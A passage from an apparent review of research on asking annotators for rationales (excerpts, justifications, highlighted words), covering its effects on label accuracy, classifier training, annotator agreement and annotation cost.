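The gain from live discussion was significantly larger (p = 0.0143). The MicroTalk copy's 6.8-point gain is close to the 5 points the original team saw between first and final answers, so the benefit of reading one opposing argument looks fairly stable on these sentences. But nearly all the sentences in both sets are "true" cases, and the groups in Cicero were small. The researchers checked that the groups started out about equally accurate, but a comparison of a dozen workers with nine could easily miss a real difference.

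Discussion also cost much more. Based on the averages in the table, each worker earned about 50 cents per sentence for discussing, compared with less than 4 cents for reconsidering. Workers spent much of the extra time waiting for a partner to reply. Chen and colleagues say that argument is probably unnecessary for many labelling jobs, and that a team training a classifier may do better with more labels, even if they are noisy. They recommend argument for difficult test sets and high-stakes decisions.

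Their other experiment used a word game based on Codenames. Workers saw seven to ten words and chose the one related to a positive clue but to none of the negative clues. With so many options, nobody can write a short argument against every alternative in advance, so MicroTalk's method does not work. Accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8% after discussion, which corresponds to 56 and then 83 correct answers out of 84 (12 workers answering seven questions each).

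The study had no comparison group, and the team had chosen questions on which experts agreed on a single best answer. Workers also had several discussions each and carried answers from one to the next. One told a partner that they had also chosen "window" until someone explained "bridge". An answer that is easy to recognise once someone points it out can spread quickly, but many labelling tasks have no such answer.

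Chen and colleagues also tested whether workers learn anything they can use alone, by having them label four new sentences without help after the main task. Workers who had never argued scored 66.7%, those who had read opposing arguments 69.3%, and those who had discussed 73.9%, but the differences were not significant. If reading arguments about earlier sentences teaches workers so little, such learning may explain only part of the 7-point difference in first answers in MicroTalk.

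### A randomized trial with question writers

Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, randomly assigned crowd workers to versions of a task that involved writing test questions rather than labelling. Each worker read a passage and wrote two multiple-choice questions about it. In one version, they also wrote one to three sentences explaining how to find the answer and what made the question hard. The researchers hoped that assessing their own work would lead workers to write harder questions.

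The researchers measured how difficult the questions were for a computer by the gap between human accuracy and the accuracy of RoBERTa, a language model they had trained on other multiple-choice questions. A larger gap means the questions are harder for the model than for people. To exclude questions that were merely unclear, the researchers focused on those where human annotators agreed on the answer.

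| Version | Gap where agreement was above 80% | Gap where agreement was unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 8.4 points | 7.0 points |
| Questions with explanations | 8.3 points | 5.5 points |
| Training and repeated feedback from experts | 13.5 points | 13.9 points |

Explanations made no useful difference to difficulty. Training and expert feedback did.

The trial's difficulty results don't measure label accuracy, so they don't show that written reasons fail to improve labels. The team discarded questions when other workers failed to agree on an answer or called the question invalid, and the discard rate is the closest measure of label accuracy. It was about 4% for questions written without explanations (66 of 1,558) and about 6% for those written with them (97 of 1,534). Explanations therefore did not make the questions clearer, although a few careless writers could account for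 a difference of that size.

The explanations help account for the result. In a random sample of 100, about 48 were copies or near-copies of others, and nearly all of these were trivial. One read "Good and deep knowledge is needed to answer this question", which would fit any question in the set. The remaining explanations were generally much better and mentioned specific details from the passage. The workers had at least 1,000 approved tasks and a 98% approval rate, and the researchers aimed to pay them at least $15 an hour, so neither low pay nor a lack of screening is an obvious cause. However, the researchers offered no reward for good explanations. Nangia and colleagues leave open whether the requirement would work better if they removed workers who submitted trivial ones.

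### Fact-checking and ratings of model answers

More recent research on fact-checking and on model answers often collects a reason with every label. Without a comparison group that gives only labels, such data can't show how requiring reasons affects accuracy.

In *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* (2021), crowd workers rated statements about COVID-19, chose a web page as evidence and gave a justification. Of the justifications, 48% contained only text copied from the chosen page, 42% contained only the worker's own words, 6% contained both and 4% contained neither. Most workers stuck to one approach throughout.

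According to the same analysis, workers made fewer errors on statements where more of the justifications included copied text, and also where more of them included free text. It interprets each result as a sign of better workers. Nearly every justification belongs to one type or the other, so a larger share of one usually means a smaller share of the other. Both patterns can therefore hold only if they are weak, and the analysis does describe the differences for copied text as small. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), which covers the same kind of task, also finds slightly fewer errors where workers copied from the page. This may be because careful workers are more likely to read the page and quote it.

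*Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (2023) had annotators explain how much information was missing from a language model's answer. An independent expert read 630 explanations and found 87% of them plausible, ranging from 74% to 94% across annotators. Some annotators wrote the correct answer instead of saying what was wrong with the model's. This shows that people can write sensible reasons for their ratings, but not whether having to write them improved the ratings.

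*Closing the Loop* (2023) compares labels with and without explanations, but its annotators read explanations written by ChatGPT instead of writing their own. The task was to spot sponsored posts on social media. Annotators who saw the explanations agreed with each other more on every measure, and the share of posts they labelled as sponsored rose by 9.46%. These changes need not mean the labels were better, since the annotators had all read the same explanations.

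### Why excerpts may work better

In the experiment by McDonnell and colleagues, requiring an excerpt was associated with a 15-point gain for single workers. Free text was associated with a gain of at most 7 points in MicroTalk and reportedly none in Revolt. These experiments used different tasks and workers, which could explain the difference in gains, so they can't show that excerpts work better than free text.

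The simplest explanation is screening. McDonnell's team let anyone take the job, while MicroTalk's workers had good records and had passed a test, so there were fewer careless workers for the rationale requirement to deter. Screening may also explain the small gains from highlighting in the study by Inel and colleagues.

Free-text justifications are also easier to fake than excerpts. A stock sentence can accompany any label, as Nangia's sample shows, and a worker can reuse it without opening the next item. An excerpt has to come from the item being judged, and a program can check that it does. Kutlu and colleagues argue that this check may make workers feel more accountable.

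The kind of mistake probably matters too. On a long web page, workers can go wrong by skimming, and having to find a passage makes skimming harder. In MicroTalk, each item was one sentence, so there was nothing to search for. Workers went wrong mostly because they were unfamiliar with the rules. A worker who doesn't know that national officials count as residents won't discover it by explaining a wrong answer, but can learn it from another person's argument. This is consistent with the larger gains from reading and discussion, but when Chen and colleagues coded why workers changed their minds about these sentences, they attributed only 18% of the changes to learning the rules and 79% to being convinced by an argument.

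## Highlighted words in sentiment annotation

Sentiment annotators decide whether a text is favourable or unfavourable, and some also highlight the words that show it. Researchers have mostly collected these highlights to train or check classifiers, so they have learned much more about the uses of highlights than about whether highlighting improves the labels.

### Film reviews with the evidence marked

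Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, worked with 2,000 film reviews, half positive and half negative, that other researchers had collected from the Internet Movie Database. The labels came from the reviewers' own numerical ratings, and the collection excluded reviews with middling ratings.

Annotators highlighted the words that would persuade someone to see the film if the review was positive, or to skip it if the review was negative. The examples they saw included "the romance was enchanting" and "don't go see this movie". They had to mark enough to make a convincing case, but they did not have to find every such phrase and could skim plot summaries.

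One author highlighted 1,800 reviews, about 8.5 phrases in each, and every training experiment in the paper uses those highlights. The author already knew each review's correct label and only had to find support for it.

In a smaller study on other reviews, two authors and two paid students each labelled 50 reviews, highlighted phrases in another 50 whose labels they already knew, and did both on a final 50. For most of them, doing both took roughly twice as long as labelling alone.

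### How a classifier learns from a highlight

A film review contains hundreds of words but has only one label, so a classifier needs many examples to learn which words matter. Annotators' highlights help by marking words that are likely to matter.

Zaidan and colleagues used a support vector machine, a classifier that gives each word in its vocabulary a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a review, and labels the review positive if the total is above zero. Training looks for the smallest weights that give every positive review a score of at least 1 and every negative review a score of −1 or lower. Using the highlights adds three steps.

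1. Delete one highlighted phrase from a training review to make a contrast example. A review with eight highlights produces eight contrast examples, each missing a different phrase.
2. Require the classifier to be less sure of the contrast example than of the full review. It does not have to get the contrast example wrong.
3. Train on the ordinary requirements and the new ones together.

The requirement in the second step is:

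y_i (w · x_i − w · v_ij) ≥ μ (1 − ξ_ij)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x_i | Training review number i, as a list of the words it contains |
| v_ij | The same review without its highlight number j |
| y_i | The label: +1 for positive, −1 for negative |
| w | The list of word weights that the classifier learns |
| w · x_i | The review's score, which is the sum of the weights of its words |
| μ | The size of the drop in score that the researchers ask for |
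| ξ_ij | The shortfall: 0 if the drop is large enough, more if it is not |

For a negative review, y_i reverses the signs, so deleting a highlight has to raise the score.

In an invented example, the only training review is positive and has three words worth considering: "superb", "funny" and "Paris", where the film is set. The annotator highlights "superb" and "funny", and μ is 0.5. The example allows no shortfall and omits some details, such as the adjustment for a review's length.

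| | Labels only | Labels and highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of "superb" | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Weight of "funny" | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Weight of "Paris" | 0.33 | 0 |
| Score of the full review | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Score without "superb" | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Score without "funny" | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Nothing in the label distinguishes one word from another, so a classifier trained only on the label weights them equally. Deleting "superb" then lowers the score by only 0.33, short of the required 0.5. To meet the requirement, "superb" and "funny" each need a weight of 0.5. Those weights already add up to the review's score of 1, so "Paris" gets a weight of 0. The classifier trained on labels alone would count "Paris" as positive evidence even in a later review that pans a film set there.

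Real highlights are noisier, so the method allows shortfalls at a price. Training minimises this total:

½‖w‖² + C Σ ξ_i + C_contrast Σ ξ_ij

The term ½‖w‖² keeps the weights small. The ξ_i are the shortfalls on ordinary reviews, and C sets the penalty for them. C_contrast sets the penalty for ignoring a highlight, and it should usually be lower than C if the highlights are less reliable than the labels.

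The researchers didn't need new software for this, because dividing the requirement by μ turns each highlight into a tiny extra training review, (x_i − v_ij) / μ, with the same label as the full review. In the example, the extra review for "superb" contains only that word, at double strength. A highlighted word that also appears elsewhere in the review is left out of the extra review, because the classifier only records whether a word is present, so deleting one copy changes nothing.

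### What the highlights added

Zaidan and colleagues tested the classifiers on 200 reviews that they had kept out of training.

| Training reviews | No highlights | Highlights on half | Highlights on all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 86.9% | 89.2% | 89.3% |
| 1,600 | 88.5% | 91.7% | 92.2% |

With 1,600 training reviews, highlights cut the average number of mistakes from 23 to about 16. The improvement was statistically significant, and highlighting only half of the reviews achieved most of it. Keeping a random share of the highlights on every review worked about as well, which suggests that annotators don't need to be very thorough.

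The classifier still needed the rest of the text. Its accuracy fell when the researchers deleted the highlighted phrases from the training reviews, and fell further when they trained it on those phrases alone.

All of these results come from one annotator, who was also an author. Zaidan and Eisner (2008, *Modeling Annotators*) repeated the comparison with three new people, each of whom labelled and highlighted the same 100 reviews. They also tried a training method that adds a second model, which predicts the words an annotator will highlight from the classifier's word weights and the annotator's habits, such as marking long phrases or ending highlights at a full stop. Training then looks for word weights that fit both the labels and the highlights. If an annotator keeps highlighting "gripping" in positive reviews, training tends to give that word a higher weight.

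| Method, trained on 100 reviews | Original annotator | New annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, labels only | 72% | 72%, 72%, 70% |
| With contrast examples | 75% | 73%, 74%, 72% |
| Second type of classifier, labels only | 71% | 73%, 71%, 70% |
| With a model of the annotator's highlighting | 76% | 76%, 77%, 74% |

Contrast examples gained only 1 or 2 points for the new annotators, or two to four test reviews, while the newer method gained 3 to 6 points. Highlights can also be useful when the label is wrong. If two people disagree about a mixed review, the classifier can still learn favourable words from one person's highlights and unfavourable words from the other's.

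### Whether highlighting improved the labels

None of this shows that highlighting made anyone's labels more accurate. In the main experiment the author never chose a label, so the highlights could only help the classifier.

The 150-review study had one task with labels only and another with labels and highlights, but Zaidan and colleagues give a single accuracy range for both tasks, 92% to 97% across the four annotators. Each annotator therefore made roughly three to eight mistakes in 100 reviews, too few for even separate figures for each task to reveal a modest effect.

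Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Why*, came closer to a proper test. They randomly assigned 332 people to different instructions and interfaces for labelling and highlighting ten film reviews. One group, included to measure time, gave only labels, and highlighting took about 2.5 times as long as labelling alone. Participants chose the label on one screen and highlighted on the next, so highlighting a review could hardly change its label unless they expected the task and read more carefully. The labels also left almost no room for improvement, since everyone in every group gave the same label on six of the ten reviews, and agreement on the other four was very high.

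No other experiment appears to have compared the accuracy of sentiment labels with and without highlighting. The accuracy gains in relevance judgments can't replace such a comparison, because the crowd workers there made many mistakes, while people judging clear-cut film reviews make few.

In *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*, Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019) gave crowd workers texts with passages already highlighted, rather than asking them to do the highlighting. The highlights saved effort but did not raise accuracy, and poor highlights could lower it.

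### Agreement on the words

People who agree on the label often highlight different words. How much they seem to disagree depends on how strictly researchers compare the highlights.

| Study | What counts as agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zaidan and colleagues | Any overlap between one person's highlight and a highlight by at least one of three others | 75% to 91% of highlights |
| DeYoung and colleagues | Each word, comparing each of two annotators with the majority of the two | Kappa of 0.71 |
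| Sullivan and colleagues | Each word, across 18 people with the same instructions | Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28 to 0.35 |

Krippendorff's alpha is a measure of agreement like kappa that works for any number of annotators. An alpha of 0.3 is low, and the same annotators had an alpha of 0.8 or more on the labels.

The overlap measure is lenient because it counts "great" and "I think this is a great movie" as a match, and a person who highlights a lot will overlap with nearly everyone. In the study by Zaidan and colleagues, the most thorough annotator marked 11.4 phrases per review and overlapped with 80% of the phrases marked by the least thorough, who marked 5.0. The least thorough annotator overlapped with only 40% of the phrases marked by the most thorough.

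The kappa of 0.71 is also inflated, because each annotator helped form the majority used as the reference. On average, annotators found 99% of the reference words, but only 69% of the words they marked were in the reference, as one would expect if it consisted mostly of words that both had marked. Comparing the two annotators directly would have given a lower figure.

To see whether better instructions would help, Sullivan and colleagues tried six versions, from "the most important words and phrases" to "ALL words and phrases", and found little difference. The typical participant marked about 12% of the words, but some marked only a few and others a third.

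The software mattered more. When participants had to click each word instead of dragging the mouse across a phrase, the median share highlighted fell from 14.2% to 5.7%. People who would have marked "worst movie I have seen" now marked "worst movie". Asking for "words" instead of "words and phrases" often reduced this to "worst" and raised alpha from 0.29 to 0.38. Where a highlight starts and ends therefore depends partly on the tool, and a researcher who treats every marked word as a reason will count some that the annotator marked only because dragging made it easy to include them.

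Annotators can also disagree about which label the same words support. In the 2007 study, one author highlighted "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as support for a positive label, and another highlighted part of it as support for a negative one. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) reports the same kind of disagreement outside sentiment, in judgments of whether one sentence follows from another. In one item, three annotators highlighted the same two words, "simile" and "metaphor", and chose three different labels.

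### Differences between groups

Highlights may also vary with the annotator's background. Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, recruited crowd workers in six groups defined by age (under 36 or over 37) and ethnicity (Black, Latino or white). The 744 people who remained after exclusions each labelled about ten items and highlighted the words that supported each label. Two of the three datasets were about sentiment, with 480 sentences from DynaSent (mostly customer reviews) and 263 from SST-2 (film reviews). Every sentence had one annotator from each group.

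The researchers compared only sentences that all six people had labelled the same way, because disagreement on the label would itself make the highlights differ. This left 209 (44%) of the DynaSent sentences and 152 (58%) of the film sentences. Agreement on labels was much weaker than in the study by Sullivan and colleagues, where people read whole reviews and could not choose "neutral".

White annotators' highlights were on average the most similar to everyone else's, and young Black annotators' were the least similar, especially on sentiment. The study also compared the human highlights with the words on which 16 language models relied most. On sentiment, the models usually matched older annotators better than younger ones, although young white annotators were an exception on film reviews.

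These differences should worry anyone who treats one person's highlights as the correct answer, but their size is uncertain. The average gap between the groups that a model matched best and worst was about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, where the average match was only 0.29. Each group had 26 people for the film sentences, and individuals vary so much in how they highlight that a few people who marked a lot or very little could shift a group's average. The researchers also excluded people whose stated ethnicity didn't match their recruitment profile. Many were Latino participants who described themselves as white, so the groups are more clear-cut than they are in the population.

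### Sentences with no sentiment to highlight

Highlighted words cannot prove that a sentence is neutral, just as an excerpt cannot prove that a web page is irrelevant. Jakobsen and colleagues discarded sentences originally labeled neutral because they considered evidence for neutrality ill-defined. They still let annotators answer "neutral" so that they would not have to invent evidence for a sentiment they did not see. The problem hardly arises in Zaidan's film reviews because they all express strong opinions.

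Leaving out neutral text can leave out most of a review. The *Croatian Film Review Dataset (Cro-FiReDa)* (2023) has labels for 10,464 individual sentences.

| Label | Sentences | Share | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 6,205 | 59% | 0.51 |
| Positive | 2,031 | 19% | 0.53 |
| Negative | 1,290 | 12% | 0.42 |
| Mixed | 862 | 8% | 0.30 |
| Sarcasm | 76 | 1% | 0.04 |

Most of the neutral sentences state facts about the film. A study limited to clearly positive and negative sentences would use only about a third of this text, and the low kappas mean annotators often disagree about which sentences belong in that third.

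Some projects keep texts that are hard to classify and let annotators decide how to label them. For the *YELP-HAT Dataset*, a collection of highlighted restaurant reviews from Worcester Polytechnic Institute, crowd workers labelled each review "positive", "negative" or "neither" and then highlighted the words that indicated the chosen sentiment. Workers who answered "neither" had no chosen sentiment to highlight.

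Neutral and mixed texts need different treatment, because a plot summary may contain no evidence of sentiment, while a mixed review contains evidence on both sides. Sullivan and colleagues asked some participants to highlight words for the label they had rejected as well as for the one they had chosen. The typical participant marked about 4% of the words as evidence against their own label, and participants agreed even less on these words (an alpha of 0.19 to 0.26). Highlighting for both labels could work for mixed texts, but it doesn't help with a sentence that only gives the running time.

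Current language models also tend to disagree with human annotators on mixed texts. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026), models matched the human label on 92% to 95% of film review statements, and most of the disagreements involved statements with both praise and criticism. The human annotator labelled "light, cute and forgettable" positive, while two models labelled it negative because of the last word. Highlights from both the annotator and the models would at least show that the two labels come from different words in the same phrase.

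### Whether classifiers still need human highlights

Researchers began to doubt the need for human highlights soon after the method appeared. *Automatically Generating Annotator Rationales to Improve Sentiment Classification* (2010) found that highlights generated by a program helped a sentiment classifier just as much as human ones.

Later classifiers learned much more about language before they saw any labelled reviews. DeYoung and colleagues used the film reviews to test a system built on BERT, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text. The system first picks out words and then labels the review from those words alone. It scored 0.914 out of 1 when trained with human highlights and 0.920 without them, a difference of about one review in the 200 tested. Another BERT classifier that used the full review scored 0.970. This is only one dataset with 1,600 training reviews, so highlights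 may still help where labelled examples are scarce. Sullivan and colleagues, summarising research up to 2022, write that many studies found marginal gains from training on highlights, or even losses.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether human highlights still make a sentiment classifier more accurate. Language models now label short film reviews almost perfectly without training on the task, so highlights could improve accuracy only slightly there.

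Researchers have found more use for highlights in checking a model's explanations. DeYoung and colleagues turned Zaidan's contrast examples into a test of whether the words given as a model's reason influenced its answer. They delete those words and measure how far the model's confidence in its label falls. If its confidence that a review is positive falls from 0.95 to 0.60, the score is 0.35. A score near zero means that the model did not need the words. The test requires no human highlights and does not measure whether the explanation looks sensible to people.

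*A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) compares the words highlighted by models with those highlighted by people. A revised version covers four models, including Gemma3 and Qwen3 from 2025. Each model labelled short film review sentences and then selected the words that supported its label. For the human highlights, Brandl and Eberle used data collected by Jakobsen and colleagues, keeping the words marked by at least half of the annotators who had chosen the correct label. They added a second set of sentences whose annotators had been given the correct label in advance.

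On English sentences, the models' word choices mostly agreed with the human highlights at a kappa between 0.4 and 0.6. When the researchers hid words from the models step by step, hiding the models' own choices disrupted the answers at least as much as hiding the words people highlighted.

Human highlights are therefore a reasonable check on whether a model's explanation would make sense to a reader, but a poor guide to which words the model used. Even as a check they have limits, because the models have probably seen these film sentences in training, as Brandl and Eberle acknowledge, and agreement was lower on harder material, such as news articles about forced labour.

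## How much time rationales take and what they cost

Published estimates of the extra time a rationale takes range from about 7%, for practised crowd workers who pasted one passage from a web page, to about 350%, for a student who highlighted about ten phrases in each film review.

### Highlighting film reviews

The table shows how long each of the four annotators in Zaidan and colleagues' small study took, in seconds per kilobyte of text (a little under 200 words).

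| | Label only | Highlight only, label known | Label and highlight | Both, compared with label only | Phrases per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 15.1 | 23.8 | 23.9 | 1.6 times | 5.0 |
| Student 2 | 6.7 | 32.2 | 30.3 | 4.5 times | 10.1 |
| Author 1 | 9.0 | 14.5 | 17.3 | 1.9 times | 6.5 |
| Author 2 | 25.3 | 37.6 | 60.6 | 2.4 times | 11.4 |

The usual summary, that highlighting doubles the time, fits three of the four annotators. The second student is the exception, mostly because they labelled very quickly without highlighting, at about 28 seconds per review. The reviews average around 700 words, so the student must have been skimming. Skimming is enough to tell whether a clear-cut review is favourable, but finding ten phrases to highlight takes closer reading. The relative increase in time therefore depends as much on how quickly people label without highlighting as on the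 highlighting itself.

The extra time averages roughly 5 to 13 seconds per marked phrase. Sullivan and colleagues' randomized comparison, in which highlighting took about 2.5 times as long as labelling alone, falls within the same range.

All four annotators were faster when they labeled reviews and marked rationales together than when they did the two jobs separately, though one of them, the paper's second author, saved only 4%. Zaidan and colleagues explain that anyone who labels a review already has to read it and notice some evidence, so only the marking is extra. They call their task almost a worst case for overhead, because annotators marked eight or nine phrases for a single yes-or-no label. They expect the overhead to be smaller where the label takes more work, as when annotators mark the names in a text and how they are related.

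One suggestion is to ask annotators for reasons only on the rarer labels, where a classifier has the fewest examples. This would save time, but annotators might start to favor the labels that need no reason.

### Marking all the evidence

Unlike Zaidan's team, DeYoung and colleagues wanted all the evidence in a document marked, so that they could check whether a model had missed any. They hired people to do this for part of their collection.

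| Documents | Annotators | Average time | Pay | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Fluent English speakers | 5 min | About $0.71 | $8.50 |
| BoolQ (Wikipedia articles, each with a yes-or-no question) | Experienced crowd workers | 21 min | $1.50 | About $4.30 |
| Reports of medical trials | Medical professionals | 31 min | $13 | About $25 |

Complete marking covered 19% of the words in a set of 50 film reviews. Zaidan's original highlights covered about 7.5% of the words in the larger set that includes those 50. The slowest of Zaidan's four annotators took about four minutes to label and highlight a review.

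The BoolQ time is harder to interpret. The articles were about 800 to 1,500 words long, at most about twice the length of a film review, but took four times as long to annotate. DeYoung and colleagues took the figure from Mechanical Turk, which counts the time from when a worker accepts a task until they submit it, so the figure includes any breaks. They hadn't expected the task to take so long and say the low hourly pay was unintended. Without a label-only time for the same documents, the figures show how long a fully marked document takes but not how much of that time the marking added.

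### One passage from a web page

Workers in the relevance experiment supplied much shorter excerpts, of two or three sentences per page. Kutlu and colleagues report that workers who had completed at least 20 tasks averaged 29 seconds per page when they supplied an excerpt and 27 seconds when they didn't, a difference of about 7%.

Workers who gave only a relevance judgment sped up quickly once they had read the instructions and got used to the task. Those who also had to supply an excerpt sped up more gradually, until both versions took the same time. Kutlu and colleagues suspect this was because people on Mechanical Turk were more familiar with plain relevance judgments.

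The first analysis averaged all workers' times, so the decline could have come from people speeding up or from slow workers quitting. A second analysis, limited to workers who reached 20 tasks, showed the same decline, so these workers did speed up.

Workers also sped up as they worked through a task in other studies that asked for evidence. In *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?*, where every rating needed a web page and a justification, workers spent an average of 299 seconds on the first statement and 180 on the eighth, with no loss of quality. *In Crowd Veritas* found that times levelled off after the fourth statement. Workers there spent most of their time on the one rating that required a web address as evidence, and only 2 to 5 seconds on each of several others. This difference doesn't show how much time the evidence added, because workers probably settled the minor ratings while they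 researched the main one.

Workers may get faster partly by learning skills that have little to do with judging. *Crowd Worker Strategies in Relevance Judgment Tasks* (2020) combined interviews and surveys with logs of workers' clicks and keystrokes, and found that common patterns of keyboard shortcuts can speed up the work and so raise hourly earnings. According to Kutlu and colleagues, the study also collected free-text justifications, found that all workers got faster with practice, and compared the gains of experienced and inexperienced workers in judging and in justifying. Each rationale therefore takes less time as a long job goes on, and a requester who times only a short pilot will overestimate the time needed.

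Even so, two seconds is very little time to find, select, copy and paste two or three sentences. Zaidan's annotators needed at least 5 extra seconds for a short phrase. Kutlu and colleagues argue that practised workers do the same thinking whether or not they have to supply an excerpt, and that the excerpt only makes that thinking explicit. That would explain why finding the sentences adds little time, but not why copying and pasting them does.

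Perhaps workers in the excerpt version read less, stopping at the first suitable passage. Kutlu and colleagues expected workers to choose passages near the top of the page to save time, but did not check whether they did. It's also possible that the people who stayed with the excerpt version were quicker than those who stayed with the plain one.

### Who the 29 seconds describe

Only about 33 of the roughly 415 workers on each version reached 20 tasks. They made about half of the judgments, roughly 50 each, while the other 380 or so workers averaged fewer than five. Workers were slower during their first 20 tasks, and only about 1,100 judgments per version, less than a third of the total, could have come after that point. The gap across all judgments was therefore probably wider than 7%, but the article doesn't report its size.

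The slow start also lowered hourly earnings. At 5 cents a page, a worker who takes 30 seconds a page earns $6 an hour, about what the practised group made. A newcomer who needed two minutes would have earned $1.50. Because both versions paid the same, the requester spent no more and the workers were not paid for the extra time.

Equal pay could also have distorted the times. If slow workers quit the excerpt version or rushed it, its average time would fall and the gap would look smaller than it was. *The Impact of Task Abandonment in Crowdsourcing*, by Han, Roitero and colleagues, describes workers who start a task and leave without submitting anything. Completion times don't include the time they spent.

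There are two reasons to think the distortion was modest. First, the team initially saw the times converge in its pilot, which paid double for excerpts, so equal pay can't be the whole explanation. But the pilot had only 560 judgments per version, so at most 28 people could have reached 20 tasks in either version. Second, Horton and Chilton (2010), whom Kutlu and colleagues cite, found that crowd workers respond to how much a task pays but hardly to how long it takes.

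### What a fixed budget buys

Kutlu and colleagues randomly sampled different numbers of the five judgments on each page and took a majority vote. Three judgments with excerpts came close to 90% accuracy, while five without excerpts reached 84% to 86%. The three take less time in total than the five if a judgment with an excerpt takes less than 5/3, or about 1.7, times as long as one without.

The table assumes that the requester pays $6 an hour and that a plain judgment takes 27 seconds. Five plain judgments per page then take 135 seconds and cost 22.5 cents.

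| Ratio | One excerpt judgment | Three excerpt judgments | Cost per page | Compared with five plain judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.07 | 29 s | 87 s | 14.5 cents | 36% cheaper |
| 1.67 | 45 s | 135 s | 22.5 cents | Same cost |
| 2 | 54 s | 162 s | 27 cents | 20% dearer |

At a ratio of 1.07, excerpts are both cheaper and more accurate. For 700 pages, the requester pays about $102 instead of $158.

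At a ratio of 2, the requester has to choose between paying 20% more and collecting fewer judgments. The original 22.5 cents per page buys an average of 2.5 excerpt judgments. Collecting three judgments on three quarters of the pages and one on the rest is better than giving some pages two, because a second judgment adds almost nothing if a coin toss settles every disagreement. At the published accuracies of 90% for three judgments and 80% for one, overall accuracy would be about 87.5%, still slightly above the plain version.

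By the same arithmetic, excerpts lose their advantage completely only when they take somewhere between 2.3 and 2.8 times as long as plain judgments. Above a ratio of 1.7, three excerpt judgments are no longer cheaper, but they are still more accurate. McDonnell and colleagues make a bolder comparison in their conference slides, calling one excerpt judgment only marginally less accurate than five plain ones. At a ratio of 2, that single judgment would cost 9 cents.

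The accuracy figures are the most obvious assumption to doubt in this calculation, because the published numbers contradict each other, but the likely corrections favour excerpts. If either the single-worker or the vote accuracies are wrong, one excerpt judgment is at least about as accurate as five plain ones, and excerpts could take almost five times as long and still break even. If only the kappas are wrong, the result stays the same.

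A more serious problem is that the two ratios come from different kinds of people. The ratio of 2 comes from trusted annotators, who had little room to improve, and the accuracy gain comes from an unscreened crowd. If highlighting doesn't make trusted annotators' labels more accurate, the requester should pay for any extra time it takes only if the highlights have another use. The same may apply to crowd workers who have passed a screening test, although MicroTalk beat extra labels on a fixed budget only with its selected workers.

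The ratio of 1.07 will not apply to a requester with only a few hundred pages, because most of the annotators will be newcomers who have to learn the task from scratch. A requester can come closer to that ratio by keeping the same people for months.

### When the highlights are the product

Highlights can also make up for the extra annotation time by improving a classifier. Zaidan's results allow a rough comparison between labeling 1,600 reviews and both labeling and highlighting 800, which would take the same time if highlighting doubles the time per review.

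| What the annotators did | Cost, in plain labels | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled 800 reviews | 800 | 86.9% |
| Labelled 800, highlighted half | 1,200 | 89.2% |
| Labelled and highlighted 800 | 1,600 | 89.3% |
| Labelled 1,600 | 1,600 | 88.5% |

Highlighting 800 reviews takes as long as labelling 1,600 and gives about the same accuracy, since the 0.8-point difference is fewer than two of the 200 test reviews. Labelling all 800 but highlighting only half takes a quarter less time and works just as well. At the second student's pace, though, highlighting all 800 would take as long as labelling 3,600. Later annotators' highlights also helped this method less than the original author's had.

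Zaidan and colleagues suspected that a "lazy annotator" would be the best value, because someone who marks only the easily spotted phrases and moves on will collect more highlights per hour than someone who goes back over the plot summary for more. The classifier did well with a random share of the highlights, which supports part of the idea. But a lazy annotator doesn't skip phrases at random, so that experiment couldn't show whether the most noticeable phrases are also the most useful for training.

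## Whether giving a reason changes the judgment or only explains it afterwards

The 15-point gain in the relevance experiment justifies paying for rationales only if other annotators would show it too, which depends on what caused it. Kutlu and colleagues suspected that workers who must supply an excerpt think more carefully and are less tempted to cheat, but they tested both ideas only indirectly, by measuring whether the labels improved.

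There are three possible explanations for why judgments differ when annotators must write rationales. Annotators may have to look for evidence and find something that changes their minds. They may take more care because they expect someone to check their reasons. Or people who are unwilling to do either may leave the work to others.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
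|---|---|---|
| Annotators look for evidence | Labels improve even if annotators know that nobody will read the reasons, mostly on long items with something to find | An equal gain on items with nothing to quote |
| Annotators expect a check | Labels improve if annotators know beforehand that someone will read their reasons, and the gain fades if nobody seems to | An equal gain after the requester promises to discard the reasons |
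| Unwilling annotators leave | The same person is equally accurate with and without the requirement | A gain among people whom the requester assigned at random and who all finished |

The relevance experiment fits all three explanations. An invented example shows how much the third alone could raise accuracy. Suppose that careful workers are right 80% of the time, while careless ones click at random and are right 50% of the time. If each group supplies half of the plain labels, those labels are 65% accurate. If the careless workers avoid the excerpt version, its labels are 80% accurate. These match the published figures for single workers, even though nobody in the example judged pages any better. What actually happened must be more complicated, because two workers from such a mixed crowd would agree barely more often than chance (a kappa of about 0.09), and the reported kappa was 0.61.

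In MicroTalk, workers had a 7-point advantage in their first answers, which they gave before writing anything. This is easier to explain by workers expecting a check than by their searching for evidence, though practice and bonuses could also explain it. If fear of a check produced the gain in the relevance experiment, the gain should have shrunk as workers found that nobody objected to their excerpts, but experienced workers gained at least as much as newcomers. This is weak evidence against fear of a check, since workers who keep getting paid may conclude that their excerpts have passed.

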